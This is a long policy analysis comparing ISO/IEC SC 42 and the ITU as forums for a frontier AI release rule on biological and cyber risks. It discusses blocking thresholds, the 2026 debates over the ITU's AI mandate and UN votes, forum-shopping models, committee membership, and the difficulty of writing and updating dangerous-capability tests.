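An AI developer that wanted to stop the biological and cyber rule would have an easier task than Microsoft did, because blocking a draft takes far fewer votes than passing one, and abstentions reduce the number further. In the first ballot on Simon and Speck, 26 of 49 national bodies abstained. Many countries lack the specialists to judge a cipher, and probably even more lack the specialists to judge a test for dangerous capabilities. If 26 of SC 42's 49 P-members abstained on a draft standard and only the other 23 voted, six votes against would defeat it.

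The developers' own staff would probably do much of the drafting, as the NSA's did, because few people elsewhere have run such tests on the most advanced models. Other experts would find their work harder to check than the NSA's, because a cryptographer can analyse a cipher from its published description, but an outsider can't confirm how a frontier model performs without access to it. Developers would also have better excuses for secrecy than the NSA had. Published test questions on biological weapons could help someone build one, and the answers could end up in future models' training data.

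SC 42 could follow SC 27's example and reject any test or threshold whose designers won't explain how they chose it, however powerful its sponsor. That approach protects users from bad ciphers, and when SC 27 turned down Simon and Speck, manufacturers could still use other ciphers the committee had already approved. But if SC 42 turned down a release test, developers would have no approved alternative and would go on applying their own tests.

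Security agencies would bring another conflict of interest. They are among the few organisations that know what a skilled attacker can do with AI, and some of them carry out attacks themselves. Such an agency might want a cyber test to leave out a technique it uses, or might refuse to say why a threshold should be lower. Nobody has shown that this is happening in AI standards. But Snowden leaked budget documents that included a request for money to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems", so experts from other countries have reason to ask whether it is. Mitchell, who supported Simon and Speck, told Menn that trust in US government participants was "now non-existent". Other countries could therefore reject a sound test just because an American agency proposed it.

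In the vote on WAPI, some national bodies held its closed development against it. ANSI has invited a wide range of participants to develop its frontier framework, but national bodies could still object that American companies and agencies had written it among themselves. If the framework failed in SC 42, its sponsors could require it in contracts at home or look for a subcommittee more likely to approve it.

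## Which governments want the ITU to work on AI, and which do not?

Governments still disagree about how much AI work the ITU should do, whereas national bodies in SC 42 argue about particular texts because that committee works only on AI. The ITU's Plenipotentiary Conference took up the question in Doha in November 2026, when it considered changes to Resolution 214, the ITU's general mandate on AI.

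A resolution of this kind directs the ITU's own work but doesn't bind any country or company. The secretariat can cite it when asking for money or starting something new. If the Doha meeting had forbidden work on AI governance, a delegation could have used the ban to oppose the biological and cyber rule before anyone had discussed the tests.

### Where the mandate came from

The United States helped to create Resolution 214. In 2022 the United States and Canada submitted one set of proposals and European governments submitted another, and the conference in Bucharest merged them. Anthony Rutkowski, a consultant writing for CircleID, describes the result as a global consensus on the ITU's activities, expectations and concerns. USCIB, which represents US companies in international forums, named AI among the resolutions of "keen interest" to its members.

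The ITU's mandate tied AI to telecommunications from the beginning. The title of its *Resolution 214* (2022) pairs AI with "telecommunications/information and communication technologies", and the opening paragraphs cite the UN's development goals and the effort to bridge the digital divide. *Resolution 101* (2024), which directs the ITU's standardization sector, covers AI "in support of" the same technologies. Neither title specifies how far beyond networks the ITU's work on AI may extend.

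The development sector also has a mandate. Egypt led negotiations on a resolution that directs this sector to give technical help and training, mainly to developing countries, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development*. Several governments and regional groups agreed only after Egypt answered their concerns.

Meanwhile the ITU's AI work was growing. In 2025 the Secretary-General began a review that catalogued more than 100 AI activities and assessed whether to expand, keep or end each one, according to the Chinese version of the ITU's March 2026 report on Resolution 214. The secretariat had also requested additional funding for AI, according to the same report to the Council. Governments at the Doha conference were therefore deciding the future of a programme that already had staff.

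### Six proposals, one of them drastic

Governments submitted six proposals to change Resolution 214, from the United States, the African Telecommunications Union, the European group CEPT, Australia, the Arab States, and China jointly with India and Viet Nam. Rutkowski calls all of them modest except the American one. If that is right, no government tried to use the resolution to turn the ITU into a regulator of AI. It is also hard to treat the ITU's AI work as a purely Chinese project, since China made its proposal with India, one of its main strategic rivals.

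According to Rutkowski, the American text would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", removed references to shared concerns, and prohibited ITU work in support of AI governance, regulation and ethics.

The first change is the hardest to interpret. "Superintelligence" usually means AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. Under that definition, the resolution would no longer have covered most of the ITU's existing AI work. But the term could also have been meant as a new name for the same technology, and then the substitution would have changed little. The third change would have mattered under either reading, because a threshold that determines whether a developer may release a model is governance by almost any definition, and probably regulation too.

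The United States filed this text late, as Addendum 10 to its submission. The ITU's index of the American documents, *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026), dates it to 25 October, fifteen days before the opening. The United States had already shown its approach in March, in its main document, also titled *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026). There it asked for no change to the ITU's Constitution and Convention, and argued that governments could better change the organisation's direction through "more dynamic mechanisms". Rewriting a resolution is one such mechanism, since it changes what the staff may work on without amending the treaty.

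### What did the conference decide?

Governments reached consensus on AI. According to the closing announcement that Gibson reproduces, the ITU is to promote the "secure and interoperable use" of AI, support international AI standards and best practices "for more efficient, resilient" information and communication technologies, and help developing countries build the skills to benefit. Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026) reported this as an expansion of the ITU's AI work.

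The wording the conference adopted is not yet public. Its decisions are in the Final Acts, and the ITU lets only authorised users read the provisional version. Until the ITU publishes the Final Acts, outsiders can't tell whether governments amended Resolution 214, which proposal's wording they used, or whether they adopted any part of the American prohibition.

The announcement supports only tentative inferences. It uses the term "AI" throughout, so the proposed change of name probably failed. It also endorses AI standards, so the conference probably didn't cut the mandate back severely. But its sentence on AI doesn't mention governance, regulation or ethics. The United States may have won that exclusion, the other governments may have dropped the subject to get a consensus, or the press office may have left it out.

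The wording that did appear is not very promising for frontier safety. "Secure" use is mostly about protecting systems from attackers, and a perfectly secure model could still help someone make a pathogen. The phrase about efficient and resilient technologies could apply to the standards as well as the best practices, which would again confine the ITU to AI for networks. Governments could find some support in this sentence either for a test for dangerous capabilities or for ruling that test out of scope.

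According to CircleID, 158 of the 179 states that attended signed the Final Acts. The 21 missing signatures are weak evidence of dissent, because delegations can fail to sign for reasons such as leaving early or lacking the right credentials. Governments that signed may not have fully agreed either, since they can attach reservations.

### The votes in New York

The UN General Assembly publishes its votes, so divisions between governments are easier to see there. Its members are nearly the same as the ITU's, though governments send different officials to each.

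In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel that writes an annual report on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and a "Global Dialogue" in which governments discuss how to govern AI. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, according to the UN's meeting record. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. More than 70 of the UN's 193 members didn't take part.

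The United States had asked for the recorded vote. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, from a UN information office, describes its objection as mandate overreach. Two of the panel's members are American academics and two are from China, according to The Republic. The panel only summarises existing research and can't make rules, so the American objection doesn't depend on whether a UN body can bind anyone. This is relevant to the ITU, whose Recommendations are also voluntary.

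Spain, which had negotiated the panel's terms together with Costa Rica, spoke in favour, arguing that AI creates an interdependence that requires "governance frameworks that no State can build by itself". Ukraine abstained because it objected to a Russian expert on the panel.

In November the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, passed a Russian draft about the same panel and dialogue. The draft affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), drawing on a UN press release, reports a vote of 79 to 57 with 47 abstentions. The Russian mission counted 42 abstentions, according to RAPSI's *UN General Assembly Committee Approves Russian Draft Resolution on AI* (2026). The full Assembly is due to consider the text in December.

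| Speaker | Vote | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | The draft favoured particular technologies and approaches over others |
| Ireland, for the EU | Against | It departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN digital process before talks on substance |
| United Kingdom | Against | The need for a vote showed that the text lacked consensus |
| Canada, also for Australia and New Zealand | Against | Mainly procedural objections |
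| Russia | For | The draft created no duplicate processes |
| Mexico | For | Supported the text, but asked governments to respect the mandates of the panel and the dialogue |
| Zambia | Abstained | Poorer countries had no secured funding to take a meaningful part in the next dialogue |

Support for the UN's AI work depended heavily on who had written the text and what it contained. RAPSI reports that other governments had accused Russia of starting parallel negotiations, quoting selectively from the dialogue's official summary, and paying too much attention to open-source technology. The last complaint is probably what the Americans meant by favouring particular technologies. Russia removed some of the disputed passages but kept others, including language on technology transfer and digital sovereignty.

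The split on AI partly reflects wider disagreement at the UN that year. The committee took recorded votes on 12 of the 13 texts it approved that day, including one on sand and dust storms. That same week, the last of the Doha conference, governments there agreed on AI without a vote, probably because the Doha text was about standards and skills and because ITU delegates usually avoid votes.

### The reasons behind the positions

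American policy on AI at the UN changed sharply between 2024 and 2025. In March 2024 the United States led the first General Assembly resolution on AI, which called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems and had 123 co-sponsors, including China. A few months later it supported a Chinese resolution on closing the gap between rich and poor countries in AI, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. In 2025 it voted against a resolution on military AI, although it had supported a similar one the year before. It warned that the text could lead to a global regime of "centralized control over a critical technology", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

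That fear of central control is the broadest American argument. The United States also objects to discussing some subjects in the wrong forum, and in the same November session it opposed a text on trade partly because it thought the subject belonged in bodies such as the World Trade Organization. Neither argument is an objection to technical standards as such, and NIST was due to take part in ANSI's July session on frontier AI.

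The United States is friendlier to the ITU than the proposal on Resolution 214 suggests. In February 2026 Arielle Roth, who heads the US government's telecommunications agency, said that the country would fight any move to make the ITU an internet regulator. On the same occasion she backed the re-election of Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, as Secretary-General, according to Convergencialatina's *United States to fight ITU move to become internet regulator* (2026). The two positions are compatible because the United States values the ITU's work on radio spectrum and satellites and wants it to stick to that kind of work. A sympathetic Secretary-General helps the United States, but she takes instructions from all the Member States, and her own report asked for more AI funding. She won nearly all the votes, so many governments that want the ITU to do more on AI must have voted for her too.

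European governments have fewer objections to the ITU working on AI. They helped write the 2022 resolution, and in Doha they proposed only modest changes. In New York they complained about procedure, because they thought Russia was using one negotiation to prejudge another. But they can be just as careful about wording as the Americans. Britain asked to delete a citation of the China-sponsored 2024 General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building from a draft ITU opinion. The EU also needs the ITU less than most, because it has a binding AI law and its own bodies to write standards under it.

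In 2024, China based its case on access, with a resolution urging wealthy countries to ensure that poorer ones have equal opportunities to use and benefit from AI. This position suits China commercially, because it has models and equipment to sell to those poorer countries, and diplomatically, because it wins their support. Access is still a real concern for their governments.

Developing countries make a related case for themselves. Cuba told the Second Committee that they need a meaningful role in creating AI and setting its rules. Zambia's abstention is more telling, because it shows that a seat in a forum is of little use to a government that can't pay for its delegates. Demand for some kind of UN role is broad. In September 2026, 128 delegations raised AI in the General Assembly's annual debate, up from five in 2022, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate*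 (2026). More of them spoke about AI than about climate change.

Before Doha, the Internet Society, which isn't a government, opposed reopening the telecom treaty. It also opposed giving the ITU a larger role in internet architecture and identifiers, because other institutions already handle these. Applied to AI, this reasoning would favour SC 42 wherever SC 42 has a standard. It is less decisive for dangerous-capability tests, because no established body has agreed on any.

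### Could a frontier standard get the consent it needs?

The UN votes make it possible to estimate how the biological and cyber rule would fare at the ITU. Suppose governments divided over it as they did in New York, and that everyone who voted for or against also replied to the ITU's consultation:

| If governments split as in | Consultation (70% of replies in favour) | Study group meeting (no government opposed) | Vote at WTSA (simple majority) |
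|---|---|---|---|
| February, 117 to 2 | Passes with 98% | The United States or Paraguay could block it | Passes |
| November, 79 to 57 | Fails with 58% | Any of 57 governments could block it | Passes |

The United States and one other government could therefore block a standard in a study group, even if every other government supported it. The assembly could still adopt the standard over their objections, but it would be voluntary, and the United States, where many leading developers are based, would have no reason to write into law a standard it had rejected.

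The United States could also stop the work much sooner. A study group needs consensus to open a new topic, and an American delegate could argue that setting a release threshold is AI governance, which is outside the ITU's job. The United States still takes part in technical work on AI, so it would probably be most likely to consent if the study group worked only on the test method and left the threshold to national governments. But the main use of a test for dangerous capabilities is to decide what a developer may release, so a suspicious delegation could object to the method as a first step towards the threshold.

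China supports the ITU as a forum, but that doesn't mean it supports strict rules. Chinese developers would have to meet the same limit, and China could block it too. Each government might also refuse to move first. A standard that needs both governments' agreement can only be as strict as the more reluctant one will accept, so at the moment it is likely to be very weak.

The governments that want the UN to do more on AI have mostly asked for skills, technology transfer and a say in decisions. Few of these requests would slow down a developer. Some of these governments might even see a rule that held back the most capable models as another way to keep the technology in rich countries. Europe has gone further than most in regulating AI, yet it voted against the November text. The governments most willing to restrict developers and those most eager to give the UN a larger role are therefore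 largely different groups. To win over the governments that want a larger UN role, a draft release rule would probably have to include something they have asked for, such as funding for their experts or help testing the models they import.

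## Would one forum write stricter rules than the other?

SC 42 could probably approve a somewhat stricter release rule than an ITU study group could, because a single reluctant government can't block one in SC 42. But developers' staff sit on many of the committees that decide how countries vote in SC 42, and they would tend to push for a rule closer to what developers already do. Economists and political scientists have studied both effects, though mostly for patents and product compatibility.

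### How a sponsor chooses its certifier

*A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) is the best-known economic account of forum shopping. In its model, a sponsor, such as a company promoting a technology, needs to convince potential users that the technology is worth adopting. Users can't judge its quality, so the sponsor takes it to a body that can. Approval from a body that approves everything would convince nobody, so the sponsor picks the friendliest body whose approval users still believe.

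Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, restate the model in a simple form. Users gain a + b + c from adopting the proposal. Here a is the strength that everyone can see, b is hidden quality that only the body can discover, and c is whatever the sponsor concedes to users, such as free use of its patents. Concessions reduce the sponsor's profit, π. The body endorses the proposal if

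a + b + c + απ ≥ 0

where α is the weight it gives to the sponsor's profit. A body with a high α lets through proposals that are bad for users. Users know this, so they adopt an endorsed proposal only if

a + c + (the average b among proposals the body would endorse) ≥ 0

Suppose, for example, that hidden quality is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 10, and that a sponsor makes no concessions and earns 10 if users adopt its proposal.

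| Visible strength (a) | Lowest hidden quality the body can accept and still be believed | Chance of endorsement | Weight on the sponsor's profit (α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −6 | 80% | 0.8 |
| −4 | −2 | 60% | 0.6 |
| −6 | 2 | 40% | 0.4 |

In the first row, the body rejects anything with hidden quality below −6, so the proposals it accepts have an average hidden quality of 2, just enough to offset the visible weakness of −2. If the sponsor of the weakest proposal went to the same body, the body would endorse the proposal as long as its hidden quality was at least −2. Users would then expect an average hidden quality of 4, too little to offset the visible weakness of −6, and would ignore the endorsement. That sponsor needs a tougher body, even though a tougher body will probably reject the proposal.

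A weak sponsor also has more reason to make concessions. Suppose a concession worth 1 to users cuts the sponsor's profit from 10 to 8.5. For the weakest proposal, the concession raises the chance of endorsement from 40% to 50% and the expected profit from 4 to 4.25. For the strongest proposal, the chance rises from 80% to 90%, but the expected profit falls from 8 to 7.65, so the sponsor would refuse.

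If developers propose a release rule for biological and cyber risks, they are the sponsors, and the rule's strictness is their concession to the "users". These are the people they have to convince, such as regulators, insurers and business customers. Regulators who distrusted the developers' own tests could push them towards a tougher forum or a stricter text. If regulators accepted any document from a recognised body, developers could choose the body friendliest to them.

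However, the model leaves out the people with the most at stake. The users it describes have reason to be sceptical because a bad proposal harms them. But a company that buys an AI system to do its accounts is no worse off than anyone else if a stranger uses the same system to make a pathogen. Most of the scepticism about a proposed release rule would therefore have to come from governments acting for the public.

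### The test of the model

Chiao, Lerner and Tirole tested the model in the same working paper, which became a 2007 journal article. They built a database of nearly 60 standards bodies in information technology, telecommunications and electronics, using by-laws, websites, a survey and interviews. They recorded the policies in force in October 2002.

Each body received a score from 0 to 4 for friendliness to sponsors, with one point each for being a special interest group, having only companies as members, deciding by majority vote, and being younger than the typical body in the sample. Another score counted the concessions the body demanded, which were commitments to license patents on reasonable terms or for free, and to take disputes to the body for a decision.

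Friendlier bodies demanded fewer concessions, as the model predicts. The correlation between the two scores was −0.53, and the relationship held after the economists allowed for differences between technologies. The economists also reported that friendlier bodies were more common in mature fields, where they expected proposals to be more attractive. The average friendliness score was 1.7 in mature fields and 1.1 elsewhere. This second finding is less certain because the regression printed in the working paper has the opposite sign from the one described in its text.

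ISO and ITU-T have identical entries on patents in the sample. Both asked for licences on reasonable terms and disclosure of relevant patents, and neither had a binding way to settle disputes. The test therefore gives no reason to expect either to be stricter than the other.

The model also predicts less when there are only a few bodies to choose from. A friendly body may then have to demand large concessions so that users will believe it, while a tough one can ask for little and still attract strong proposals. In the data, the link between friendliness and concessions was weaker in fields with fewer rival bodies. The average body had about 14 others in its field, and frontier AI safety has fewer serious candidates. In *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, Lerner and Tirole found that a sponsor with few bodies to choose from has to concede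 more than it would like. By the same logic, each new AI standards body could make it easier for developers to avoid a strict rule.

Patent licences are also a poor guide to catastrophic risks. A company knows roughly what it gives up when it waives royalties, and its customers can read the licence. Nobody knows how likely a given model is to contribute to an epidemic, and a bad threshold may look fine for years. Compatibility standards differ too, because a product that doesn't work with others loses buyers quickly. These studies help explain how sponsors behave, but they can't show how strict a threshold for dangerous capabilities would be.

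### Which countries get their way at ISO and IEC?

Büthe and Mattli's *The New Global Rulers* (2011) examines which countries gain most from international rules that private bodies write. ISO and IEC account for about 85% of international product standards, according to the book's description. The book's chapter on them, *The Politics of Nuts and Bolts—and Nanotechnology*, argues that their procedures favor countries whose companies get involved early, before anyone else contests the text.

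To do this, a country's companies have to hear about a project in time and then agree on what they want. A coherent national system helps with both by passing information down from the international committees and combining companies' interests into a single position. Büthe and Mattli (2011), in *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy*, conclude that European countries have such systems for product standards and the United States does not. They find the reverse for financial rules. European interests therefore tend to prevail in international product standards, and American interests in private financial regulation.

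Büthe and Mattli support the argument with surveys of businesses in several countries and industries. The surveys can show which companies feel well informed and influential, but not whether their influence made a standard safer. Büthe and Witte (2011) similarly think Germany often has an advantage in international standards, though they also see merits in the American system. China has since "dramatically" increased its participation and leadership in ISO and IEC, according to *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition*.

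On this argument, Germany and China should do well in SC 42, because each has one main organisation that coordinates its position. The United States should do worse, because ANSI leaves the writing of standards to many separate groups. Frontier AI may be an exception, because only a few American companies lead the field and the INCITS project lets them agree on a text before other countries have one. Fragmentation matters less at the ITU, where the government speaks for the country.

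A well-organised country gets more of what it wants, whether that is a strict rule or a weak one. If China has become more influential in SC 42, for example, its effect on a release threshold depends on whether Chinese officials would accept such a limit for their own developers.

### Who pays for a release rule, and who can block it?

The biological and cyber rule would burden a small group. A developer that holds back a model pays for the tests and loses revenue while it waits, and its home government may worry about losing ground to a rival country. Almost everyone would benefit from a lower chance of an engineered epidemic or a major cyberattack, including people in countries with no AI industry, but nobody could identify the attacks the rule prevented. Companies that stand to lose a lot usually organise better than a public in which each person gains a little.

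The voting rules then determine how many of the countries that lose out must agree. Suppose 49 countries are negotiating how many days a developer must hold back a model for outside testing. One country would accept no more than 5 days, 11 would accept up to 20, and 37 would accept up to 60. All of them vote, and each opposes anything above its limit. These numbers are invented, but the voting thresholds are real.

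| Forum | Longest period that could pass | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ITU study group, regulatory text | 5 days | One government can block anything longer |
| WTSA vote | 60 days | 37 of 49 is a majority |
| SC 42 draft standard | 60 days | 12 opponents are one short of the number needed to block |
| SC 42 draft standard, if one more country lowers its limit to 20 days | 20 days | 13 opponents can block anything longer |

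In either forum, a rule can be only as strict as the least willing group able to block it will accept. In an ITU study group, one government can be enough to block a text. In SC 42, it takes about a quarter of the countries voting, so the rule can be stricter if only a few countries oppose it. But this advantage is fragile. As the last row shows, developers would cut the period by two-thirds if they persuaded one more mirror committee.

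A reluctant government might also accept stricter rules in exchange for something else it wants, or because the alternative is worse. If several large markets were about to pass conflicting laws on testing, a developer might prefer a single international standard, even one it disliked. The European Commission can apply similar pressure under the AI Act, which allows it to write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies fail to deliver adequate standards. In February 2026 it said it had no current plans to do so.

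A body that is hard to satisfy won't necessarily produce strict rules. People who work in standards told Chiao and colleagues that bodies requiring consensus or a large majority are much less likely to endorse a proposal than those that decide by simple majority. A high voting threshold hinders a company that wants approval for its technology, but it helps a developer that would rather have no release rule.

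Putting governments in charge doesn't guarantee strict rules either, because a ministry charged with promoting the national AI industry may want a weaker rule than an independent engineer would. Chiao and colleagues noted that government-only bodies might be open to pressure from national companies, and their results held when they grouped these bodies with company-only ones. Governments can also trade away a testing clause for a concession on an unrelated subject.

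Unlike companies, however, governments have to deal with an epidemic when it happens, and voters can punish those that failed to prevent it. A government that took the risk seriously could therefore demand more than any developer would offer. But any other government could block those demands in an ITU study group, so with the same countries taking part, SC 42's rules allow a stricter text.

### Who sits on the committees?

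The countries' positions would differ between the two forums, though, because companies help decide those positions in SC 42. Who sits on SC 42's working groups, and on the national committees behind them, therefore partly determines how strict a text it approves.

The most detailed evidence comes from Europe, where JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, writes standards for the EU's AI Act. CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of the committee's members. For *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched LinkedIn and other online sources and found 143 people who said they were involved in JTC 21 or whom others described as involved.

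| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies made up 55% of the committee. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, but most of those firms had only one representative. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the committee.

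The count relies on what people say about themselves, and the researchers could not confirm every name. It may well overstate the consultants' share, because consultants use LinkedIn to find clients and civil servants mostly don't, though Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias between groups.

The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the number of registered experts at more than 200. It accepted that industry had a majority and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical work. A year later, replying to an inquiry that followed a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, the Commission instead cited a JTC 21 questionnaire, launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The results are on a platform that only participants can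 use.

The two counts may be consistent. If the questionnaire classed consultants as independent, Corporate Europe Observatory's own sample would give a similar result, since 62% of the people in it did not work directly for a company. The dispute would then be about whom the consultants represent. They don't have to declare their clients publicly, and the Commission rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own expert groups because those rules would exclude companies that make AI systems.

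The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission's review of finished standards is meaningful (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). But she encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open about their procedures.

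National committees matter more for the final vote, and a few of them publish their members. BSI's AI committee in Britain had 89 members, with more than half from industry and two from civil society. Corporate Europe Observatory put civil society at 4% of the French committee, and 30 of the 52 members of the Dutch committee were from industry. These committees also shape their countries' positions in SC 42, so their membership matters beyond Europe.

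One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about meetings where people from seven countries voiced similar opinions, apparently independently, but all turned out to have the same line manager. This complicates Büthe and Mattli's argument about national systems, because a large company can build a coalition of countries without involving any of their governments. Membership lists also don't show how few people do the work. An official on one national committee estimated that about 20 people follow the work closely and at most five write the text.

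There is less evidence at the international level. A 2004 study found that industry and consultants made up half of the participants in ISO's work, and non-governmental organisations 3%. Anonymous sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that SC 42 was almost entirely made up of large technology companies, but gave no count. The group's report also identified SC 42's chair as a vice president of Huawei's research arm, although the United States holds the secretariat. None of this evidence covers the ITU, so it can't show that the ITU's study groups are more balanced.

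The effect of this membership on the text is harder to show. The best example is ISO/IEC 42001. A Microsoft employee edited the standard in SC 42, and an expert who sat on both committees said that large American companies then pushed JTC 21 to adopt it for the AI Act. The Commission ruled it unsuitable, partly because it covers risk to the organisation, whereas the Act covers risk to people's health, safety and rights. JTC 21 went through the text line by line instead, and the dispute delayed work on its own quality management standard by more than a year.

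The same companies took part at both levels, so a change in membership probably can't explain why Europe asked for more. The Commission had a law to apply and was prepared to reject a standard that fell short of it. In Lerner and Tirole's terms, the Commission was a sceptical user that checked the standard's quality for itself. Neither SC 42 nor the ITU has an equivalent customer for a frontier safety standard.

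JTC 21 also has influential members who don't work for large companies. An EU-funded association of small businesses leads the working group on risk management and quality management, and a trade union confederation leads the one on inclusiveness. But JTC 21 mainly deals with high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment software, so its disputes about discrimination and product quality are weak evidence of how its members would vote on a test for biological weapons risk.

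### Could companies make the rule stricter?

Developers know the most about testing their own models, and some may want a stricter rule than most governments would propose. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties told Corporate Europe Observatory that a working group often starts with an empty page and asks for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can offer it as a first draft. Shrishak saw this as a way for companies to make compliance easy for themselves.

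Letting developers draft the rules can also raise the minimum for everyone else. Suppose one developer already holds its models back for 30 days of outside testing, while a rival releases them immediately. A 30-day rule would require no change from the careful developer and would stop the rival from winning customers by skipping the tests. The careful developer therefore has a commercial reason to write a fairly demanding draft, and can explain from experience how to meet its requirements.

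The company would normally have no interest in a period longer than 30 days, which would cost it money too, so it would probably oppose a stricter rule even if the evidence supported one. It might also add paperwork that only a large company can afford, which would burden smaller competitors without making any model safer. A rival could join the same working group and object, and the rival's home country might vote against the draft.

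Most of the evidence from AI standards so far suggests the opposite. The expert who sat on both committees said that lobbying by technology companies had often kept ISO and IEC texts to recommendations, because requirements cost industry a lot of money. But those texts applied to a wide range of AI products, so requirements would have cost nearly every participating company money.

A frontier release rule would bind only a few developers. Most of the other companies on the mirror committees, such as equipment makers, banks and hospital suppliers, buy AI models or build on them. Some would resent waiting for a new model, but others would be glad that someone had tested it properly. If the leading developers disagreed about the rule, these customers' votes could decide what a national body supports.

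## Which forum could get the technical content right and keep it current?

A strict rule is little use if the test behind it is poor or out of date. SC 42 is better placed than the ITU to write a sound test for frontier models, because its experts work on AI and it already has a series of standards on testing. But neither body revises its texts nearly as fast as developers release models. A committee in either body would probably settle for rules on how a company organises its testing, and leave the tests themselves to someone else.

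A committee writing the deep version of the biological and cyber rule would need people who have tested frontier models, access to the models, a way to handle findings too dangerous to publish, and a quick way to revise the text.

### Who has tested a frontier model?

SC 42 had more than 800 experts in September 2025. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024) gives the same figure for a year earlier, but the number of active projects rose from 44 to 61 over that year. The projects cover subjects such as data quality, health software, language processing and financial services. Probably only a small share of these experts know how to test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

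The leading AI developers have mostly stayed out of standards work. *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) found that only Google and Microsoft among the leading AI organisations had joined the American mirror committee for SC 42, and that none had joined the British one. Six years later, experts told Roberts and Ziosi that OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies were still largely absent. These companies have no tradition of such work and little reason to learn it. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process.

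Some of the missing expertise is now coming from elsewhere. James Gealy works for SaferAI, a French non-profit that models AI risks, including how frontier models could make cyberattacks worse. He edits ISO/IEC 42119-8, the Singaporean proposal on benchmarking and red teaming, and leads a new preliminary work item on AI model safety, according to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models*. A preliminary work item lets experts explore a subject before anyone proposes a full project. The American framework on frontier risks could bring in more of the developers' staff, since the Frontier Model Forum supports it.

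The ITU would start with less relevant expertise. Its AI standards have mostly covered the use of AI in networks, as Roberts and Ziosi point out, and the engineers in its study groups know networks best. But it has recruited outside specialists before. After its 2018 AI for Good summit, it set up a focus group on AI for health, whose aims included standard benchmarks for medical AI. It could set up a similar group to develop benchmarks for dangerous capabilities if governments agreed.

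### What can a committee test, and what can it safely read?

Neither the ITU nor SC 42 tests models. Their committee members debate a text and rely on whatever test results participants bring. A government can put staff from its AI safety institute on its ITU delegation, and a national body can register the same people as experts in SC 42. But Roberts and Ziosi found that links between the standards bodies and these institutes appeared weak in 2025. SC 42 does have a formal liaison with MLCommons.

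A standards committee can't try out a draft test method without access to the model. Laboratories usually improve a test method by running it on the same object and comparing results. Anyone can buy a shipping container to test, and anyone can query the public version of an AI model. But that version has safeguards that block dangerous requests, so outsiders can't easily measure what the underlying model could do. Only the developer can provide a version without the safeguards, and it can refuse to do so.

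Secrecy is harder to arrange than access. A report on which safeguards failed could help an attacker, as could the questions in a biological test. SC 42 would send a committee draft to 49 national bodies and their mirror committees, while ITU drafts go to governments and companies from an even larger group of countries. Both groups include rival powers. In June 2026, ISO and IEC updated their guidance on using AI tools in committee work to cover confidentiality, intellectual property and data protection, according to ANSI's *ISO and IEC Publish Updated Guidance on the Use of AI* (2026). Those are ordinary concerns for a committee, unlike the need to keep a laboratory protocol from some of its own members.

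The finished standard would be public in either case, and charging for it would not protect any dangerous content. ITU-T Recommendations are free to download, whereas ISO and IEC normally sell their standards. SC 42 had to ask for permission to give away ISO/IEC 22989, its standard on AI terms, so that policymakers and the public could read it. The ITU's policy is better for most technical content, because researchers and small companies can find mistakes in a text only if they can afford to read it.

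A committee could avoid this problem by standardising how the test is built and leaving the questions out of the published text. The standard could specify who writes the questions, how many there must be, the human expert baseline and the margin for error. A trusted organisation would hold the questions. But national bodies would then have to approve a test they couldn't inspect, and SC 27 rejected the NSA's ciphers largely because the designers wouldn't explain them in enough detail.

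### How long does an AI standard take?

ISO projects run for 18, 24 or 36 months, according to Roberts and Ziosi. The best-known AI standards took at least as long as the slowest of these:

| Document | Work had begun by | Published | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989, AI terms | January 2019 | 2022 | At least 3 years |
| ISO/IEC 42001, management systems | October 2020 | December 2023 | 38 months |
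| IEEE 7003, algorithmic bias | January 2019 | 2024 | At least 5 years |
| ISO/IEC TR 20226, environmental effects of AI | Between October 2023 and September 2024 | July 2025 | 10 to 21 months |
| ISO/IEC TR 21221, benefits of AI | Between October 2023 and September 2024 | September 2025 | 12 to 23 months |

The two January 2019 dates come from Cihon's list of projects already under way, so those projects took longer than the table shows. The documents completed fastest are Technical Reports, which provide information but set no requirements.

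The ITU's formal approval steps can take as little as a month, but any committee spends most of its time agreeing on a draft. The ITU's focus group on AI for health spent five years on preparatory work alone.

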